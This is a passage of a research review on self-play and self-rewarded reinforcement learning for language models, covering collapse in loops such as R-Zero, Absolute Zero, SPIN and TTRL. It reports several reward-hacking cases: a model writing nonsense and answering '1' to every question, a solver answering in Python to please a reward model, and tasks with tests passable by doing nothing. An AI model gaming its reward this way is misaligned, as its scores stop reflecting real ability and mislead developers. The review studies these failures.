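These experiments are small. Each run in the main design had 50 training problems and 30 held-out ones, and a model may fail sooner when it practices on so few. The model's answers were sampled 16 times per problem, and many of the step-by-step scores are multiples of one-sixteenth, so a single step's score may depend on very few problems. The 200-step run used one seed, as did a trial on Google's Gemma-3-4B, which rose to 32.8% and ended at zero. In the results' favor, the paper plainly reports that its proposed remedy, a memory of which training choices had worked before,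 made no clear difference at 7B, so Lin did not need a dramatic collapse to make the remedy look good.

If the collapse is real, self-play may not be the cause of some of the decline in self-play loops. Neither running the answers through a program nor using problems the model hadn't written prevented the collapse. A fair test of a loop would therefore include a second model that takes the same number of training steps on a fixed set of problems. Without that comparison, researchers could easily blame the proposer for damage that reinforcement learning would have caused anyway.

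### Narrowing in Absolute Zero

A model's answers can become less varied while its accuracy is still rising. According to Lin's summary of *Progress or Regress?* (2024), pass@1 rose during repeated self-training while the variety of answers and performance on unfamiliar kinds of problems fell.

Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025), in *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, looked for the same pattern in Absolute Zero, using the 3B and 7B versions of Qwen2.5-Coder. The trained models had higher pass@k than the originals at small k, but lower pass@k at large k. Self-play seemed to make the models more reliable on problems they could already solve, without enabling them to solve new ones. The loss at large k was not statistically significant, so there may have been no loss. Any loss was milder than in the basic loop, where pass@1 and pass@8 fell together.

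Policy entropy fell during training, but it stayed higher in a 3B run that never updated the model in its proposer role. Chae and colleagues suggest that training one set of weights for two roles doubles the pressure toward less varied outputs. The proposer's outputs remained more varied than the solver's at both model sizes.

The proposer was still producing harder problems. The team collected 800 output-prediction problems from different stages of training and had the trained and original 7B models try each one eight times. Problems from later stages had lower solve rates and longer answers. Because the same two models attempted every problem, this is better evidence of rising difficulty than the solve rate of a solver that is also changing. Entropy can therefore fall while problems get harder, so low entropy alone doesn't mean that a loop has begun to fail.

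Chae and colleagues also replaced Absolute Zero's proposer reward with one like R-Zero's, which is highest when the solver succeeds half the time. Final validation accuracy dropped by 2%. A 50% success rate may be the wrong target for this system, or the exact reward may matter less than other parts of the loop.

### Fine-tuning toward reference answers

SPIN uses a fixed set of prompts and reference answers, so its problems cannot degenerate, but the model it trains can still get worse. *SPACE* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) ran SPIN for five iterations on two 7B models, Mistral and Zephyr, and compared it with a proposed replacement. The table shows averages over ten benchmarks.

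| Model and method | Before | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, SPIN | 48.42 | 48.51 | 47.82 | 49.33 | 48.61 | 48.57 |
| Mistral, SPACE | 48.42 | 50.18 | 51.48 | 51.83 | 52.03 | 52.43 |
| Zephyr, SPIN | 44.88 | 46.69 | 47.53 | 48.25 | 47.78 | 47.26 |
| Zephyr, SPACE | 44.88 | 47.42 | 48.06 | 48.46 | 48.69 | 49.00 |

SPIN peaked in the third iteration on both models, then lost 0.76 points on Mistral and 0.99 on Zephyr. The losses were small, but they left Mistral with almost no net gain after five iterations. On grade-school word problems, Mistral's score fell from 40.26% to 34.70%, below its starting score.

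Wang, Chen and colleagues trace the trouble to SPIN's training objective, which depends only on a difference:

log[p_new(reference) / p_old(reference)] − log[p_new(own) / p_old(own)].

Each term measures how much more likely the new version of the model is than the old one to write an answer. Training adjusts the weights to make the first term larger than the second. If the model's own answer is the same as the reference, the terms cancel whatever the weights are, so the objective stays constant and provides no signal for changing them. That would explain a plateau better than a decline.

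A second observation, which explains more of the decline, is that the difference can grow even while the model becomes less likely to write either answer. If the first term is −1 and the second is −3, the difference is 2, which looks like progress, but the reference answer has become less likely. Wang, Chen and colleagues found that this happened in SPIN's first iteration. SPACE instead trains the model to classify each answer separately as reference or generated, which makes the reference answers more likely and the model's own answers less likely.

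SPACE was still improving when the runs ended, which makes it one of the clearer cases without a decline. Its gains on Mistral shrank from 1.76 points in the first iteration to 0.40 in the last. With extra training on the answers the model generated for the first iteration, performance leveled off below what a second iteration achieved with newly generated answers.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator*, describe SPIN and its relatives as ways of imitating the reference answers, and propose a variant, SPIF, that limits how large the training reward can become. With SPIF, the 4B Qwen3 model's average over four benchmarks rose by about 2.4 points in the first iteration, 0.7 in the second and 0.4 in the third. They ran six iterations, and performance leveled off after the third. One would expect this plateau without a collapse from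 a method that keeps pulling the model toward the same answers.

In the same team's tests, SPIN was still improving in its third iteration on the 4B model and on Mistral. That doesn't contradict the SPACE results, where performance peaked at the third iteration, because a test that ended there would have missed the decline.

### How far the evidence reaches

A short run often can't show whether a method will eventually decline. In Wang and colleagues' comparison, every method except the basic loop had its best round between the seventh and the ninth. If the study had ended after five rounds, only the basic loop, one of six methods, would have shown a decline. Several reported successes come from short runs. Huang and colleagues ran R-Zero for three rounds, and its 8B models performed best in the last. The larger Absolute Zero models kept improving beyond 200 steps, but their runs lasted only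 500.

The models are also few and small. Most of the runs used Qwen models with between 3 and 8 billion parameters. Llama, Mistral and Gemma models appear too, but usually in one or two experiments each. The largest model, a 14B Qwen that Li, Zhang and colleagues trained, went through only three iterations. These results don't show when a model hundreds of times larger would peak, or whether it would peak at all.

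Some of the tests were also run by researchers promoting alternatives. Wang and colleagues proposed a method for stopping early, and Wang, Chen and colleagues proposed a replacement for SPIN, so both groups had reason to show the older methods declining and less reason to tune them well. Wang and colleagues used a learning rate, which controls the size of each weight adjustment, ten times higher than Lin's, and too high a rate can damage a model by itself. Rivals may therefore have exaggerated the declines or made them happen earlier. But Huang and colleagues reported R-Zero's decline in their own paper, and gains were already shrinking in Chen and colleagues' original SPIN run, so the evidence for the pattern doesn't come only from rivals.

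There is much stronger evidence that gains shrink than that performance eventually falls. Gains shrank in nearly every run with several measurements, regardless of who ran it. The losses range from less than a point for SPIN to almost everything in Lin's longest run, and most methods that avoided a fall kept a fixed set of reference answers or stopped early. Long runs don't always collapse, since self-play runs of about 200 rounds with the proof assistant Lean as the verifier have ended in a plateau.

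## What goes wrong with the generated problems

A solver may stop improving because the proposer has stopped giving it anything to learn. Benchmark scores don't show this, so several teams examined the generated problems. They found that proposers repeated old problems and wrote others that were trivial, ill-posed, or impossible.

A reward based only on the solve rate permits all of these faults. For example, R-Zero's difficulty reward is the same for four very different problems if half of the solver's answers agree on each. One might be a new problem that needs a method the solver has only partly learned, another last round's problem with different numbers, the third a long sum on which the solver often makes mistakes, and the fourth an ambiguous problem that the solver reads one way half the time. Checking answers with a program would expose some ambiguous problems, but the reward still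 wouldn't favor new problems over old ones, or deep problems over tedious ones.

### Old problems in new words

Li and colleagues designed R-Diverse after finding that R-Zero's measure of repetition was misleading. Judged by the methods needed to solve them, the questions became more similar to each other and to those of earlier rounds. Yet the repetition penalty fell from round to round, as if the questions were becoming more varied.

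R-Zero's penalty covers only the current batch, so the proposer can reuse a few successful ideas over many batches while each batch looks varied. Comparing words also misses many repeats within a batch. Three of the generated questions were the same problem, counting the ways to arrange the letters of "MATHEMATICS" with no two vowels adjacent, with slightly different openings. Others kept the wording and changed the numbers. Repeats are hardest to spot when the story changes. If a farm has chickens and rabbits with 35 heads and 94 legs, the number of rabbits follows from x + y = 35 and 2x + 4y = 94. A question about motorcycles and cars, given the number of vehicles and wheels, leads to the same pair of equations but shares few words with the farm question.

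R-Diverse compares solutions instead. A coding model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, turns each question into a short Python function with neutral variable names and the numbers as inputs. A second model converts the function into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its content. The system scores the similarity of two questions by the angle between their vectors, and a score of 1 means the vectors point the same way. The farm and vehicle questions should produce almost the same code and so score close to 1. This method does not detect flawed questions, because the coding model is instructed to guess what an ambiguous question meant and write code for that.

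R-Diverse also keeps the vectors of earlier questions that passed the task filter. For a new question, let M be its similarity to the closest stored question and A its average similarity to all of them. The memory penalty is

0.5 × max(0, M − 0.5) + 0.5 × max(0, A − 0.25).

With M = 0.9 and A = 0.35, the penalty is 0.25. Li and colleagues' version of the difficulty reward has a maximum of 0.5, so the penalty cancels half of the most a question can earn. The part based on M discourages near-copies, and the part based on A discourages questions from areas the proposer has already covered heavily. R-Diverse also keeps the within-batch penalty, but bases it on code rather than words. Old questions still make up 30% of the solver's training set so that it doesn't forget earlier skills.

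As another check for repetition, the team had GPT-4o compare each new question with the three most similar earlier ones. The share it labeled as duplicates rose from 71% to 84% in R-Zero and fell from 59% to 53% in R-Diverse.

The duplicate shares are high partly because the definition is broad. GPT-4o is instructed to count two questions as duplicates if they need the same core technique, such as the quadratic formula, and to lean toward "duplicate" when in doubt. Many exercises in a textbook chapter would count as duplicates under that definition. The rise in R-Zero is also hard to interpret alone, because each round adds to the pool of earlier questions, which makes a close match more likely even if the proposer keeps generating the same kinds of questions. The contrast with R-Diverse is better evidence, because its share fell even as its pool grew.

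R-Diverse reduced repetition and also scored much higher than R-Zero. After five rounds, its 4B model averaged 52.6 on seven mathematics benchmarks. R-Zero's 4B model peaked at 49.1 in round three, then fell to 42.9, close to the untrained model's score. The 8B model finished at 56.5 with R-Diverse and 53.1 with R-Zero.

R-Diverse's average rose in all five rounds, but not always because of gains across all tests. In round four, the 4B model's average rose 0.95 points only because its AIME 2025 score jumped from 6.25 to 16.04. Its average on the other six tests fell by about half a point. In round five, it improved on all six of those tests. Five rounds were also too few to rule out a later decline, and in Wang and colleagues' longer comparison, R-Diverse declined after round eight.

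Li and colleagues removed parts of the system to see which ones mattered.

| Version of R-Diverse (4B model) | Mathematics average |
|---|---|
| Full system | 52.59 |
| No old questions in solver training | 51.18 |
| No penalty for the closest match | 50.60 |
| No penalty for average similarity | 50.64 |
| Neither memory penalty | 49.88 |
| No memory penalties and no old questions | 49.62 |
| Code comparison without vectors | 51.05 |
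| Vectors without translation into code | 50.79 |
| No comparison by solution | 50.50 |

Removing the whole memory component lowered the score by 3.0 points and removing the comparison by solution lowered it by 2.1, yet R-Zero, which has neither, finished 9.7 points below the full system. Either component alone seems to have prevented most of R-Zero's fall, as would be expected if repetition caused much of the decline and each component could reduce it. But Li and colleagues did not measure whether R-Diverse also kept its pseudo-labels more accurate, which could explain part of the benefit. The smaller differences in the table may be noise, since the jump in the AIME 2025 score alone moved the average by 1.4 points.

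The reward may not cause all of the repetition. Yu and colleagues found that even before self-play training, GPT-5.5's queries varied little when it was given no example questions, with a Vendi score of only 11.1, close to DeepSeek-V4's. A loop with no outside examples may therefore start with a narrow range of problems, which training then narrows further.

### Trivial problems

Absolute Zero starts from a trivial program, f(x) = x, which Zhao and colleagues chose deliberately. Their task filter doesn't exclude other programs this trivial. The only deterrent is the proposer's reward, which is zero for a problem that the solver always gets right. Such a problem still enters the store, where the system can later use it as an example for the proposer or to fill a gap in the solver's batch.

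Identity-like programs were common in a variant that the team later dropped. To make problems steadily harder, the model had to build about half of its new programs from one to three earlier ones. Given an earlier program g, it was supposed to write a function f that did something further with g's output, but f often returned that output unchanged, so that f(g(x)) = g(x). If g sorted a list, for example, the new program would only sort the list.

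The reward does not prevent this shortcut. If the solver predicts g's output correctly half the time, it should do about as well on a program that only repeats g's output, so the proposer can get as much reward for the copy as for the original. Zhao and colleagues suggested running the programs and penalizing any whose output matched g's. They left that for future work and went back to the simpler method, since the variant had not clearly improved results.

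They also found programs that gave away the answer in a variable defined outside the main function. Performance on the self-play tasks dropped when the team deleted these variables, and it fell significantly when they deleted comments, some of which explained what the program did. The comments may have been hints that made otherwise impossible problems solvable. Deleting them also meant that the proposer was rewarded for programs that differed from the ones it had written. A lower score on the self-play tasks may only mean that they had become harder. Still, the team kept both the variables and the comments, and the experiment is a reason not to assume that every apparent fault in a problem makes training worse.

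Rewarding variety made no significant difference in Absolute Zero either. The team tried giving the proposer extra reward for code that differed from the examples in its prompt, and for inputs and outputs that had rarely come up before. The code comparison counted text edits, so it had much the same weakness as R-Zero's word comparison. Renaming every variable changes much of the text without changing the problem.

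In R-Zero, the trivial problems are often plain school arithmetic. In *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution*, Dineen, RRV and colleagues (2026) ran a version of the loop for five rounds and found that its questions became much easier after the first round. Between rounds one and two, the average share of the solver's answers that agreed rose from 0.50 to 0.86 with the 4B model and from 0.71 to 0.92 with the 8B model. By round five, only 6.4% of the 8B proposer's questions fell in the difficulty range that the task filter accepts. One question was how many batches it takes to bake 60 cookies on five trays that hold 12 each, to which the answer is one.

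R-Zero's reward doesn't explain this drift, since a question earns nothing for difficulty when all the solver's answers agree. Dineen and colleagues attribute the loss of variety to the proposer settling early on a few templates, but that doesn't explain why the templates would be easy. Their version of the loop also rewards the solver for matching the proposer's stated answer, rather than the majority vote as in the original, so the same drift may not occur in every R-Zero run.

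Other questions are trivial but look difficult. Li and colleagues use a question from round four as one example of R-Zero's questions becoming more sophisticated. It concerns sequences of n positive integers in which any two terms must satisfy a condition on their greatest common divisor, and the solver must find the smallest n that allows more than 100 different sums. The answer is 1, because a single term can be any positive integer when there is no second term to compare it with. A solver could easily get this wrong by attempting a complicated solution, and the proposer would then receive a reward because the solver's answers disagreed. Proposers that write theorems for a proof assistant can similarly make their statements artificially complex.

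### Impossible tasks and wrong answers

A reward for difficulty can also favor tasks that nobody could complete. In *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training*, Kuba, Gu and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct both to write instructions, as the proposer, and to follow them, as the solver. A separate reward model, trained to predict which answers people prefer, scored the solver's answers. The proposer's reward was the negative of the solver's average score, so it rose when the solver did worse. An impossible instruction could therefore earn the proposer the highest reward, whereas Absolute Zero gives a proposer nothing for a problem that the solver never gets right.

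The examples that Kuba and colleagues published fit this concern. After 500 training iterations, the proposer generated a question about how Montessori classrooms differ from traditional ones. After 1,000, it generated a request for a working submarine that could dive to 100 meters using one 12-liter scuba tank. After 1,500, it generated a request for a new programming language, combining Python and Haskell, in under 1,000 characters. The solver's responses to the last two included a warning that the task was extremely challenging, if not impossible, followed by an improvised answer. Three examples don't show how common such requests were, but the team also reports that some runs eventually degenerated into "adversarial nonsense".

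The solver also found a shortcut. With one reward model, it answered most requests in Python, even when code clearly didn't help. Kuba and colleagues responded by adding a quality score to both roles' rewards. The original model rated each request and answer on seven points, including whether the instruction was clear and whether the answer addressed it. None of the points directly covers whether the request is possible.

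The quality score helped in one of two experiments. The team used GPT-4o to judge each trained model's answers against those of the original Llama model. When self-play started from the original model, the win rates were nearly equal, at 40.6% with the quality score and 40.1% without it. When it started from a model that had already trained on an existing set of instructions and won 40.9% of comparisons, self-play raised the rate to 43.1% with the quality score and lowered it to 40.0% without it. The difference may come from better requests or from better feedback on the answers, because the quality score also changed the solver's reward. Kuba and colleagues say that training with the score could continue "effectively, indefinitely", but they don't report scores from a long run that would confirm it.

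A more direct way to avoid impossible tasks is to make the proposer show that each one can be done. *Self-Challenging Language Model Agents* (Zhou, Levine and colleagues, 2025) did this for agents that use software tools, for example to handle returns at an online shop. The proposer explores the shop's database, then writes an instruction, a program that tests whether an agent has carried it out, an example solution and three attempts that should fail. If the instruction is to exchange a water bottle for a glass one, the test checks the database for the right exchange, and one of the attempts that should fail might be an exchange for the wrong item.

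The system runs all this code and discards tasks that don't behave as they should. Llama-3.1-8B's tasks rarely survived.

| What the proposer must supply | What the filter checks | Tasks that survive |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction and test | The test runs | 47.7% |
| The same, plus an example solution | The solution also passes the test | 9.5% |
| The same, plus three failed attempts | The failed attempts also fail the test | 5.2% |

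One of the researchers then examined 50 of the agent's attempts for each version in the shop environment. Requiring a solution greatly reduced the number of impossible tasks, such as returning an order that did not exist. But it increased the number of tests that were too lenient, some of which an agent could pass by doing nothing, because example solutions pass lenient tests more easily. For example, if 10 of 100 tasks have lenient tests, and the solutions pass all 10 of those but only 9 of the 90 stricter ones, more than half of the 19 surviving tasks have lenient tests.

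Adding the failed attempts eliminated this fault from the sample. But many tasks were still impossible because their instructions left something out. For example, an instruction to return "one of my latest orders" doesn't specify which order will pass the test. Running the solution doesn't reveal the omission, because the proposer wrote the code for one particular order.

Training on the tasks that survived filtering raised the 8B model's average success rate from 12.0% to 23.5% across four environments. An earlier method, in which the proposer wrote only instructions and the model judged its own success, reached 12.9%. The new method's proposer also explored each environment before writing, so the tests may not account for the whole difference. The proposer stayed fixed and wrote the tasks before training began, so this was not a repeated loop. Filtering also had a drawback: it made the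 8B model's tasks more uniform in difficulty, as measured by the length of the example solution. A 70B model's tasks kept most of their range.

R-Zero's mathematics questions come without any such evidence that they can be solved. Another question that Li and colleagues present as sophisticated asks for arrangements of "MATHEMATICS" in which the vowels stay together in alphabetical order and no two identical letters are adjacent, and then for a probability among those arrangements. No arrangement meets these conditions, because alphabetical order puts the word's two As side by side.

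Wrong answers were much more common than badly posed questions in the audit by Dineen and colleagues. They had GPT-4.1-mini solve each question and compared its answer with the proposer's. For the 8B model, the proposer's answer was right on 81% of questions in round one, 46% in round two and 38% in round five. Of the 510 questions that passed the task filter in round five, GPT-4.1-mini judged 465 to be well posed, but only 163 had the right answer attached. These figures aren't directly comparable with the label accuracy that Huang and colleagues measured for R-Zero, because those labels came from the solver's votes.

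Dineen and colleagues also claim that the proposer gets the maximum reward when all ten of the solver's answers are right and the proposer's own answer is wrong. Under their formula, the proposer would get no reward, because the reward depends on disagreement among the solver's answers and all ten agree. The task filter would also reject the question. This mistake affects their explanation of the wrong answers but not their count of them.

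### Testing whether better problems help

Faults in the generated problems that increase while scores fall may not be causing the decline. Both could result from something else, such as damage from too many updates. The evidence that a fault is the cause is stronger if researchers remove it and the solver's performance recovers, as in R-Diverse.

Dineen and colleagues tried to restore variety with vocabulary dropout, which limits the tokens the proposer can use. For each batch, their program blocks a new random quarter of all tokens, apart from those needed for formatting, so the proposer can't depend on the same phrases. This raised the Vendi score by about 15 at both model sizes. Raising the sampling temperature to 1.5 or above to make the proposer's choices more random produced too few valid questions for the loop to run. The table compares round five with and without vocabulary dropout.

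| | 4B, R-Zero | 4B, dropout | 8B, R-Zero | 8B, dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that passed the filter | 946 | 1,222 | 510 | 1,408 |
| Judged well posed | 850 | 925 | 465 | 1,112 |
| With the right answer attached | 275 | 269 | 163 | 325 |
| Solver's benchmark average | 38.3 | 36.5 | 39.4 | 43.8 |

With dropout, the 8B solver scored 4.4 points higher and the 4B solver scored 1.8 points lower, although the questions became more varied for both. Dropout also doubled the number of correctly answered questions for the 8B model but left it almost unchanged for the 4B model. The 8B improvement may therefore come from more correct training data as well as more variety. Two models are too few to settle this, and the scores are noisy. AMC accounts for about 1.8 of the 4.4 points, and the R-Zero average on that test has a standard error of 7.7. With only 15% of tokens blocked, the 4B model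 scored 39.3, a point above R-Zero.

To test the questions outside the loop, the team took the 8B proposers' round-five questions, kept only those whose answers GPT-5-mini confirmed, and trained a new 4B model on each set. The model averaged 41.3 with the dropout questions and 38.2 with R-Zero's, compared with 30.1 before training. This supports the view that variety helps even when the answers are right, although nearly half of the 3.1-point gap comes from AMC, a small test. It also shows that R-Zero's late questions, with the wrong answers removed, could still improve a model that had not already practiced on similar ones.

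Zhou and colleagues tested variety more directly by training agents on 200, 400 or 800 filtered tasks and increasing the number of attempts at each. More attempts always improved performance on the training tasks. On separate test tasks, they slightly hurt the agent trained on 200 tasks, barely helped the one trained on 400, and steadily improved the one trained on 800. So repeating a small set of tasks can stop helping even if the tasks have passed every check. But variety and careful filtering don't guarantee stable training. When the team trained with GRPO on their filtered tasks without tuning it carefully, the success rate suddenly dropped to zero near the end, much as it did in Lin's experiments on fixed programming problems.

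## Experiments that reward a model for agreeing with itself

By the time a self-play loop declines, its questions and pseudo-labels have usually both changed, so it is hard to tell which caused the decline. Several teams have isolated the labels by taking questions from existing collections and using the model only to supply the reward. Since these experiments have no proposer, any decline must come from the reward or from the training itself.

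### Ten questions

Suppose a model trains on ten questions. On six of them, it gives the right answer with probability 0.6. On the other four, it gives the right answer with probability 0.3 and one particular wrong answer with probability 0.5. Its accuracy starts at (6 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.3) / 10 = 0.48. If the vote always picks the most likely answer, training rewards the right answer on six questions and the wrong one on four. Accuracy rises to 0.60 and stops there, because the model now always gives the rewarded answer. Agreement, the average share of answers that match the majority, rises from 0.56 to 1, and a developer without the true answers could measure only agreement.

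On each of the last four questions, training makes the popular wrong answer more likely and the right one less likely, so the wrong answer wins the next vote by a larger margin. If each update doubles the wrong answer's odds, its probability rises from 0.50 to 0.67, then 0.80, then 0.89.

*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes two ways a vote can fail. The sampled majority may differ from the model's most likely answer by chance, or the most likely answer may be wrong. Taking more samples fixes the first problem, but when the most likely answer is wrong, it makes the vote more likely to choose that answer.

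A proposer that searches for harder questions will tend to find more on which the model's most likely answer is wrong. In the table, the probabilities stay the same and only the mix of questions changes.

| Right majority | Wrong majority | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 questions | 4 questions | 0.48 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 6 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 7 | 0.39 | 0.30 |

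Training harms the model once the majority answer is correct on fewer than about 43% of the questions. R-Zero's difficulty reward is highest when half of the model's answers to a question agree, which would encourage a shift toward questions whose majority answer is wrong. The falling accuracy of R-Zero's labels is consistent with this.

The example treats each question separately. In a real model, all the answers depend on the same weights, so training on one question changes the answers to others. In the experiments, this made some results better than the example predicts and others much worse.

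### One answer to every question

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model, with this kind of reward. At each step, the model wrote 32 answers to each of 16 problems. For comparison, the team also trained the model on true answers. They used three collections of problems: 12,000 from MATH, 919 from old AIME exams, and about 17,400 harder ones released with DAPO.

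Early in training, voting worked about as well as true answers. At its peak, it roughly doubled the model's average accuracy on three held-out competition tests, whichever collection the model trained on. On the DAPO problems, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps, at about three-quarters of what true answers eventually achieved, and then collapsed, while training on true answers kept improving the model. Voting on the MATH problems also led to a collapse after more than two passes through them.

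By step 1,200, the model was writing a few unrelated words or symbols and then giving 1 as its final answer to every question, which was an easier way to make its answers agree. For example, when asked how many positive perfect squares below 2023 are divisible by 5, it wrote "espionage" and answered 1 (the correct answer is 8). The reward jumped just as accuracy fell, and the model's outputs moved sharply away from the original model's.

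This is much worse than the result in the ten-question example, where the model settles on a separate answer for each question and stays right on six. A model that answers 1 to everything gets the same perfect reward but is right only when the answer is 1. Shafayat and colleagues suggest that models are more likely to do this on hard problems, where learning to be consistent is easier than learning to solve them.

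Three remedies helped:

- **Stopping early.** Accuracy peaked at nearly the same step on every test, so a labeled sample of 1% of the DAPO problems was enough to show when to stop.
- **Freezing the labels.** The team took the votes once, from the original model, and trained on those labels throughout. Training was more stable and the model did about as well. Answering 1 to everything no longer pays when the labels are fixed and differ between questions.
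- **Using easier questions.** Training on the easiest third of the DAPO problems prevented a collapse over three passes and matched the results of true answers on the full set. Choosing problems by how strongly the votes agreed worked too, so this remedy needs no labels.

The last remedy may only delay the collapse. Agreement on the easy problems soon reached about 90%, which left little to learn from, and the team acknowledges that longer training could still cause a collapse. Training on easy problems also conflicts with the purpose of a proposer, which is to keep making problems harder. A larger model, Qwen3-14B-Base, also collapsed on the full DAPO set but not on the easy third.

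### Other ways to reward confidence

Voting is one of several rewards a model can supply for itself. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) compared five of these rewards on the DAPO problems. They used Qwen3-1.7B-Base and tuned each method separately.

| Reward | What earns a high reward | How training went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | An answer that matches the most common one | Gradual decline |
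| Self-certainty | Next-token probabilities that are far from even | Gradual decline |
| Token-level entropy | Little uncertainty about each next token | Repetitive text |
| Trajectory-level entropy | Likely tokens, averaged over the response | Repetitive text |
| Probability | A high probability for the whole response | Very short responses |

The last three failures follow from the formulas. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a ten-token response has a probability of 0.35 and a 100-token response about 0.00003, so the probability reward favors short responses. Averaging over tokens removes that advantage, but the model can then raise its average by repeating predictable phrases.

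Tuning delayed or hastened the decline but almost never prevented it. With voting, the most stable settings delayed the collapse to about step 1,000, or four passes through the problems. Training with 32 answers per question collapsed within 180 steps, while training with eight lasted a full pass. More votes make it easier to identify the most likely answer, but they also push the model toward it more strongly.

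He and colleagues argue that self-made rewards work when the answers the model prefers at the start are usually right. They prove that voting drives the probability of the initial majority answer to 1 if each update makes the majority answer more likely and the majority answer to a question never changes. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) has a similar result.

To test this, they trained the model on 25 problems one at a time, with trajectory-level entropy as the reward. On 22 problems, the model's preferred answer stayed right or stayed wrong as its confidence grew. On two it changed from wrong to right, and on one from right to wrong. But training on one problem at a time rules out help from other problems, so this design was likely to favor an explanation that treats each problem separately.

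The proof also can't explain the worst collapses. He and colleagues date a collapse to the point when fewer than 1% of the model's answers receive the reward that the true label would give. This requires the model to agree on wrong answers to nearly every question. If each question had kept its original majority answer, the figure would have settled at the percentage of questions whose majority answer was right at the start, which is 60% in the ten-question example. Majority answers must therefore have changed from right to wrong, as they did when Shafayat and colleagues' model began answering 1 to everything.

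There is better evidence that the starting model matters. Across seven models, those that stayed stable longer under voting also gained more from ordinary training on true answers. Larger models did not always stay stable longer. The 1.7B Qwen3 model was stable for longer than the 4B one, and OctoThinker-3B for longer than OctoThinker-8B. In R-Zero, however, the larger models declined later.

In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) found that voting helped only the Qwen model specialized in mathematics. The general Qwen2.5-3B improved on science questions for a while, then collapsed after 500 steps. Self-certainty led to collapse in every setting they tried, although He and colleagues had found it one of the two slowest to fail.

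Rahman and colleagues also changed the starting model. Voting did not help Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. It did improve the base version of that model after the base model trained on worked reasoning, and improved it more when extra training on mathematical text came first. Training on only the final solutions to the same problems did not have this effect. This is stronger evidence than comparing existing models, which differ in many ways.

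The same team tested wrong labels directly by replacing true answers with the model's most frequent wrong answer. On mathematics and science, Qwen models still improved with up to 70% of the labels wrong, while Llama models got worse at 50%. Wrong majorities may therefore do less harm when the labels stay fixed than when they change with the model. R-Zero falls between these two cases because it keeps its labels for up to 15 steps, then has the updated solver vote again.

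### Training on the test questions

Voting has produced some of its largest gains in test-time reinforcement learning, where a model trains on the test questions without seeing the correct answers. In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had the model write 64 answers to each question for the vote and used 32 of them for training. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B separately on each of four tests.

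| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 12.9 | 40.2 |
| AMC | 35.6 | 68.1 |
| MATH-500 | 46.7 | 83.4 |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 29.1 | 27.7 |

On MATH-500, training on the answers the model voted for worked nearly as well as training on the true answers to the same questions. Training on one test also raised scores on the others, so the model had not just memorized answers. These results show that a model can improve a great deal on a known set of questions without labels, but not that it could keep improving on a steady supply of new ones.

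The size of the training set seems to matter. He and colleagues trained on between 32 and 16,384 problems for 600 steps each. Runs with 128 or fewer problems stayed stable, and those with 512 or more collapsed. On a small set, the model soon gives consistent answers to every question, all advantages become zero, and training has almost no further effect. A self-play loop keeps adding new questions, so it is more like training on a large set.

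Some of TTRL's gain probably came from learning to finish an answer. Before training, the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 25.9% on the easiest of MATH-500's five difficulty levels, compared with 36.3% on the middle level. Its responses to the easiest questions averaged 2,339 tokens, close to the limit of 3,072, so it was probably failing them for reasons other than mathematics. After training, those responses averaged 624 tokens and the score was 71.2%. On the hardest level, the score rose by only 16.8 points, to 39.2%.

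Zuo and colleagues offer another explanation, which they call a "lucky hit". At the start of training on AIME 2024, only 37% of the 7B model's majority answers were right, but 92% of its individual answers received the correct reward. The model's wrong answers varied, so when the majority answer was wrong, most other wrong answers differed from it and correctly received no reward.

The reward is worse than the 92% suggests. Suppose two of ten answers agree on a wrong value and win the vote, one is right, and the other seven are all different wrong answers. Seven of the ten rewards are correct, but GRPO gives the two winning wrong answers an advantage of +2 and the right answer −0.5. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) points out that GRPO pushes harder toward the winning answer when agreement is weaker. It proposes giving a positive reward only when one answer is clearly ahead. *Tool Verification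 for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead uses a tool to check the votes. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) notes that safeguards based only on the votes still depend on the model's own answers.

### New ability or more consistent answers

He et al. conclude that self-generated rewards reinforce the answers a model already tends to give and do not add knowledge. That seems to conflict with a result from Zuo et al., who found that after TTRL, a single answer from the model was right more often than the original model's majority vote. Such an improvement could not happen in the ten-question example, because accuracy there stops at 0.60, the share of questions for which the majority answer is right.

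An appendix to He and colleagues' own paper has similar evidence from more samples. The original 7B model's majority answer over 1,024 samples was right 50.8% of the time, while a single answer after TTRL was right 68.1% of the time. (He and colleagues identify the test as AIME 2024, but the scores after training match those that Zuo and colleagues report for AMC, so it was probably AMC.) Some questions must therefore have gone from a wrong majority to a right one. He and colleagues also trained a model on each of six problems where the reward mostly favored wrong answers, and it learned to solve two other problems that it had been getting wrong. The model had also learned to solve those two when trained on them directly, so its answers to them may have been easy to change from wrong to right.

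*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) explains how wrong labels can have this effect. A training step adds up the changes suggested by every question in a batch. With 64 or more questions, a question's own label accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's answers to it. If 100 wrong labels push the weights in unrelated directions, their combined push is about ten times that of one label, compared with 100 times if they all push in the same direction. Before training, votes and true labels moved the weights of five models in the same direction on average, within the margin of error.

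Wrong labels stop canceling out when they have something in common, as in the extreme case of a model that answers 1 to every question. Wilson and colleagues measured this with the cosine between two updates, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are unrelated. Reversing 20% of the true rewards at random left the cosine at about 1, but reversing 20% according to response length cut it to 0.29.

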